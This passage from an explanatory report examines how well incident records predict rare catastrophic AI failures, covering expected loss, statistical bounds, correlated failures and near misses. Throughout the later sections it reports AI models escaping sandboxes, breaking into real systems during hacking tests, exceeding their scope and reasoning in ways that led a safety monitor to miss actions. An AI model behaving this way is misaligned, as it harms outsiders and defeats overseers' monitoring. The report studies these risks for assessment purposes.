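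More realistic tests should be harder for a model to distinguish from real use. Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) built one, called DelusionEval, from the transcripts of 18 people who reported psychological harm. A model receives part of a real conversation and writes the next reply. The long, repetitive and sometimes strange history is difficult to fake, though these 18 people are not a sample of ordinary users. A company could also check for the problem directly by having the same clinicians rate the model's replies in test cases and in similar real conversations, without telling them which are which. If the model does much worse with real users, its test scores overstate how safe it is.

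## Rare catastrophic failures

Most counted incidents harm one person, or the people in one crash. Some AI products could also harm thousands of people at once, for instance by making the same mistake in every hospital that uses them or by helping an attacker shut down a power grid. Such events are too rare to give a rate, so the question is whether a good record on frequent small harms helps predict them.

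A low rate of small harms can indicate a low risk of large ones if both have the same causes. Late braking causes both dented bumpers and deaths, so a fleet of cars that brakes earlier should have fewer of both. But a chatbot that replies badly to suicidal users has a different fault from one that explains how to grow a dangerous virus, and a company could fix the first fault without changing the second.

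### Equal rates, unequal losses

Products E and F are invented AI agents that order medicines for hospitals. Each causes 100 incidents a year, and each incident harms one patient. F also has a 1% chance per year of sending a wrong dose to every hospital at once, which would harm 50,000 patients. To find the expected loss, one multiplies the yearly frequency of each kind of event by the number of people it harms, then adds the results:

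expected loss from F = 100 × 1 + 0.01 × 50,000 = 600 patients a year

| | Product E | Product F |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary incidents per year | 100 | 100 |
| Chance of a mass event in a year | 0 | 1% |
| Expected number of patients harmed per year | 100 | 600 |
| Chance of no mass event in five years | 100% | 95% |

F is six times as harmful on average, but after five years the two records will probably look the same. Even if the mass event happened, F would have 101 incidents that year instead of 100, an increase of only 1%. Counting patients harmed instead of incidents helps only after the mass event. Over five years, F's observed average would be about 100 patients harmed a year if no mass event happened and about 10,100 if one did, so it would almost never be near the true average of 600.

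Judging products by their incident rate can also reward makers for the wrong improvement. If F's maker halved the number of ordinary incidents, F would appear twice as safe as E, although F's expected loss would fall only from 600 to 550.

### How long a clean record would have to be

Aircraft engineers faced this problem when computers began to control flight. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Such a system runs for an average of 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before it fails. Engineers testing 10,000 copies at once would wait an average of 114 years to see a failure.

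Engineers usually fix software when it fails. Butler and Finelli used data on six programs to try to predict future reliability from the improvement after each fix. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to less than 0.1% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would need 23 fixes to reach the target, but the last fault would be so rare that finding it would take about 340,000 years of testing. For the other programs, it would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

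Some safety-critical systems are required to have a failure probability below one in a billion per hour. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisit their 1993 paper, which was prompted by such requirements. The 1993 paper considered failure-free testing, trends from past fixes, models of a system's structure, and arguments from good engineering practice. It found that combining them supports stronger claims than any one alone, but not enough to show that a system meets such a requirement. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood likewise describes the levels of reliability that anyone can justify scientifically as "relatively modest".

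Popular AI products seem to escape this limit because they accumulate use so quickly. If a billion people each used a chatbot for an hour a week, they would reach 10 billion hours in ten weeks. But if the risk grows with use, a larger number of users also creates more opportunities for a catastrophe. With U hours of use a year and no catastrophe in T years, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3 ÷ (U × T) per hour. Multiplying by next year's U hours gives

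upper bound on catastrophes next year = 3 ÷ T

Three years without a catastrophe rule out only an average of more than one a year, whether the product has a thousand users or a billion. The record is even less informative if use doubles every year, because next year's use will be about as large as all past use combined. The upper bound for the next year then stays near three catastrophes, however long the record is.

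Nobody believes that chatbots are about to cause three catastrophes a year, because people also know something about the products and the world.

### Adding a modest belief

A Bayesian analysis can include prior knowledge, but an ordinary one requires a complete prior, which few experts could honestly supply for an event that has never happened. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) explains that conservative Bayesian inference requires less. The analyst takes every prior that fits the available evidence, updates each one with the product's record, and reports the worst result.

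For example, suppose engineers are 90% sure that a product cannot cause a mass event, perhaps because it controls nothing important. They won't say how dangerous it is if they are wrong. The product then runs for three years without a mass event.

If the yearly risk in the doubtful 10% were very high, an event would probably have happened already. If it were tiny, next year would probably be safe too. The worst case lies in between, at a yearly risk of about 26%. A product with that risk gets through three years without an event 0.74³, or 40.5%, of the time. By Bayes' rule, the clean record lowers the probability that the product is dangerous from 10% to

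0.1 × 0.405 ÷ (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.405) = 4.3%

Multiplying this by the 26% yearly risk gives a 1.1% chance of a mass event next year. Repeating the calculation for other records and starting beliefs gives the following worst cases.

| Years without a mass event | Worst-case chance next year, if 50% sure at the start that it is impossible | If 90% sure at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10% |
| 3 | 7.7% | 1.1% |
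| 10 | 2.6% | 0.37% |
| 30 | 0.9% | 0.13% |

Three clean years reduce the worst case from 10% to 1.1%, whereas the rule of three could not rule out one event a year. But most of the reassurance comes from the initial belief, and without one the method guarantees nothing. After three years, the worst case for engineers who started out 50% sure is seven times as high as for those who started out 90% sure.

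These figures are upper limits, and the true risk could be far lower. But a 1.1% annual chance of harming 50,000 people means an expected 560 or so people harmed each year, more than five times as many as the 100 ordinary incidents harm. To lower this limit soon, the engineers would need better reasons for their initial belief, such as a proof that the software cannot send an order above a safe dose. Waiting for more years without an event would lower it much more slowly.

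### One model serves everyone

The calculations above treat each hour or year of use as a separate trial. This is reasonable for human drivers, since one person's mistake doesn't make a stranger in another city brake late. But millions of people may use the same AI model, so a flaw in it can affect all of them on the same day.

Suppose two products have a million users each, and every user has a one-in-a-million chance of being harmed each day. With the first product, the harms are independent, and about 3,650 people are harmed over ten years. With the second, the harms all happen together, so each day there is a one-in-a-million chance that the product harms everybody. The average harm is the same, but the second product has a 99.6% chance of harming nobody in ten years.

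*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that as failure-free runs accumulate, a conservative assessor can eventually have to become less confident in a product. This happens when the assessor starts with weak evidence and cannot rule out that runs tend to succeed or fail together. A fairly good product with independent failures should show a few of them in a very long record. If none appear, a worse product whose runs all succeed or all fail together becomes a better explanation.

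*The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) is more reassuring for assessors with different prior knowledge, whose conservative confidence is close to what it would be if they assumed independence. So how much correlated failures reduce confidence depends partly on what the assessors know beforehand. Independence may be a tolerable approximation for ordinary harms from chatbots, because users and their conversations differ so much, but it is a poor one for a faulty update that reaches everyone overnight.

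Safeguards can also fail together. Engineers often protect a system with two independent checks, but Butler and Finelli warned that tests cannot establish this independence at the failure rates that matter. If two safeguards each miss 1% of dangerous actions independently, 1 in 10,000 gets past both. But if half of the actions that get past the first also get past the second, 1 in 200 gets past both, which is fifty times as many.

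Anthropic found such a link when it investigated four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 kept writing that its surroundings were simulated. Anthropic later gave the transcript to another AI model that monitors for dangerous behaviour. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because this reasoning led it to conclude that no real harm was occurring. It flagged about half of them when the reasoning was removed.

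### The product keeps changing

An incident record describes the versions of a product that produced it, and later versions may behave differently. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on tests in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain the model. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, while Mythos 5.2, released five months later, did so in 3.1%. Someone who judged the new version by the old one's record would overestimate how often it does this by a factor of more than twelve.

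Part of the fall may be due to models getting better at recognising tests. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) points out that awareness of being tested appeared to shape a choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. The post criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour.

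A new version can also be less safe. Anthropic recreated parts of the cybersecurity incidents in a simulation and counted the runs in which each model took a severely harmful action, such as planting malicious software. The share was 22% for Claude Opus 4.7, 39% for Opus 4.8, 82% for Mythos 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic cautions against relying on the exact percentages or ranking because the test software pushed the models towards misbehaviour, but Mythos 5 did much worse than every other model in the test.

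Anthropic's account of the misbehaviour suggests that nobody would have predicted it from earlier records. The company had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of them partly on impossible tasks that rewarded the model for accepting failure instead of getting round a restriction. It released the other version because employees found it much more usable and its slightly worse alignment scores were within the normal variation between training runs. Anthropic now thinks that leaving out those tasks was a mistake and probably contributed to the misbehaviour.

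One update can also reduce some dangers and increase others. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the model did better than Opus 5 in long conversations about biological weapons but worse in those about surveillance and influence operations.

Even a small risk per update can add up. If each update has a 1% chance of introducing a serious new danger, a company that releases 20 updates in a year has an 18% chance of introducing at least one (1 − 0.99^20). Years of safe use of older versions would not rule this out, though testing each new version could reduce the risk.

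### New uses and deliberate attacks

The conditions in which a model is used can change even if the model does not. A chatbot that only writes text cannot delete a company's records, but the same model could if someone connected it to the company's database. It would have had no opportunity to do so in its millions of earlier conversations.

The runs in Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, far more than a short chat. They also differed from the company's own safety tests, which had never included an exercise that gave mixed signs about whether it was real or simulated and had no permitted solution. The company's pre-release checks did not reveal misbehaviour this serious.

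More capable models can also do more damage when they misbehave. Pogorelec quotes Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Mozilla, as saying that Mythos 5.2 found roughly twice as many vulnerabilities in Firefox as its predecessor, by Mozilla's discovery metrics. A model that can find twice as many ways into other systems could do more damage each time it escapes its limits, even if the number of escapes stays the same. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) relies partly on experience with earlier models to argue that hidden severe misalignment is unlikely, but lists sudden changes in capabilities and tendencies as a limitation.

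Attackers create a different problem because they search for rare failures on purpose. Suppose one prompt in 10 million makes a chatbot give dangerous instructions. Ordinary users would hardly ever find it by accident, but an attacker can automate the search, build on prompts that nearly work, and publish the one that succeeds. Anyone who copies it can then cause the failure at will. The one-in-10-million rate measures how often people trigger the failure by chance, so it is almost useless for estimating the risk from attackers.

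Counts of blocked requests don't measure the risk from attackers either. Pogorelec reports that the safeguards on Claude Fable 5.2, the public version of the same model, blocked about 55% fewer requests in early testing than those on Fable 5.1. Anthropic says the new safeguards are just as robust, which would mean they block fewer harmless requests. But the number of blocks would also fall if more dangerous requests got through, so an outsider would need to see tests with known attacks to tell which had happened.

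### When a long record does count

Safety engineers in some industries rely on long operating records. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems such as emergency shutdown equipment, allows a manufacturer to argue that a component is "proven in use". The manufacturer must first meet several conditions, and a general-purpose chatbot would fail most of them.

| Condition for relying on past use | A typical chatbot |
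|---|---|
| The component has a limited, clearly specified function | Responds to almost any request |
| The record covers the same version and configuration | Changes every few months, or more often |
| Past conditions of use closely match the planned ones | Gains new tools and tasks |
| Somebody reliably detects and records failures | Users may not notice or report a failure |
| The record is long enough for the claimed failure rate | Has a large amount of use, mostly with older versions |

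For equipment in continuous use, the standard's least demanding safety level requires fewer than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours. Showing this with 99% confidence takes about 460,000 hours without a failure. The most demanding level requires fewer than one per 100 million hours, which takes about 460 million failure-free hours to show with the same confidence. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the standard itself describes ultra-high reliability as difficult to demonstrate by statistical testing.

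Some AI products could meet these conditions. A model that reads one type of X-ray, never changes, and always has a radiologist check its results could build up a useful record, and so could one fixed component of a driverless car. In each case, the record would support a safety claim about only that version and use, which is much weaker than "this company's AI is safe".

Aviation investigators also learn from experience, because crews report malfunctions and a type of airliner may fly with much the same software for years. If a type flew 100 million hours without a catastrophic software failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate would be three per 100 million hours. That is strong evidence, but the bound is still 30 times the target of one failure per billion hours.

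Regulators therefore can't wait for such a record before they allow an aircraft to fly. Johnson and Butler report in *Design for Validation* that the British regulator certified the Airbus A320 while admitting that it could not fully verify the software. They recommend designing systems that have few interacting parts and that engineers can check mathematically. Large AI models are hard to check this way, but a simple limit outside the model may not be. For example, a separate program could refuse every medicine order from the model above a fixed dose.

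### Near misses

Analysts can also learn from events that could have led to a catastrophe but didn't. Such near misses are more common than catastrophes, and they can show which safeguards failed. Reports of AI agents defying their users, like those in the study of posts on X, may include some. In a simple estimate,

catastrophes per year = near misses per year × chance that a near miss becomes a catastrophe

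If a company detects every near miss and records four in a year, the exact 95% interval for the underlying yearly rate is 1.1 to 10.2. The chance that a near miss becomes a catastrophe is usually much less certain. If it could be anywhere between 1 in 100 and 1 in 100,000, the estimated yearly chance of a catastrophe ranges from about 1 in 90,000 to 1 in 10. Better counting would narrow this range only a little, so finding out what stopped each near miss from getting worse is more useful.

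Anthropic's four cybersecurity incidents did some real harm and were near misses for much greater harm. All four happened in exercises that asked a model to retrieve hidden data from a fictional target. A configuration error had left the models connected to the internet, although they had been told they had no access. The four incidents involved seven runs, because four of the runs attacked the same company and count as one incident. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the incidents. It later found the fourth among transcripts that the first search had missed. It then ran a wider search of 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

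The UK AI Security Institute had a separate incident in its own tests, for which it had deliberately provided internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations.

| Transcripts or runs examined | Runs with unauthorised actions affecting outsiders | Share |
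|---|---|---|
| 481 million in Anthropic's widest search | 7 | 1 in 69 million |
| 141,000 cybersecurity transcripts in its first search | 6 | 1 in 23,500 |
| 43 runs at the UK AI Security Institute | 9 | 1 in 5 |

The share in the top row is so low largely because most of those runs, which included training exercises and many tests unrelated to cybersecurity, gave the model no comparable opportunity. The bottom row is closer to how the model behaves when it has internet access and a difficult hacking task. However, it covers 43 runs, which leaves a 95% interval from 10% to 36%, and the model's safeguards against hacking were off. The bottom row therefore doesn't give a rate for ordinary use, and Anthropic says it does not know how often the conditions in its own simulations arise in ordinary use.

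Replaying a near miss can show whether it ended well because of a safeguard or luck. In one incident, an internal research model stopped attacking after identifying its target as real. Anthropic reran the model from that point, and it stopped in only about 5.5% of the reruns. This suggests that the model would usually have continued, but a list of incidents would record only that it stopped.

Anthropic found no attempt by the models to coordinate with other agents or hide what they did, and says the hacking safeguards on its public models would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. The company expects this behaviour to be unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling the model to carry out a cyberattack. A catastrophe would therefore require further failures beyond a repeat of these incidents, but nobody has measured how likely those are.

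After disclosing the incidents, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", according to a September 2026 system card. This is a reasonable response to evidence that a dangerous sequence of events can begin, even if it did so in only seven of hundreds of millions of runs. But unless the company assigns probabilities to these ratings, outsiders can't calculate how much the near misses changed its estimate or check that estimate against later events.
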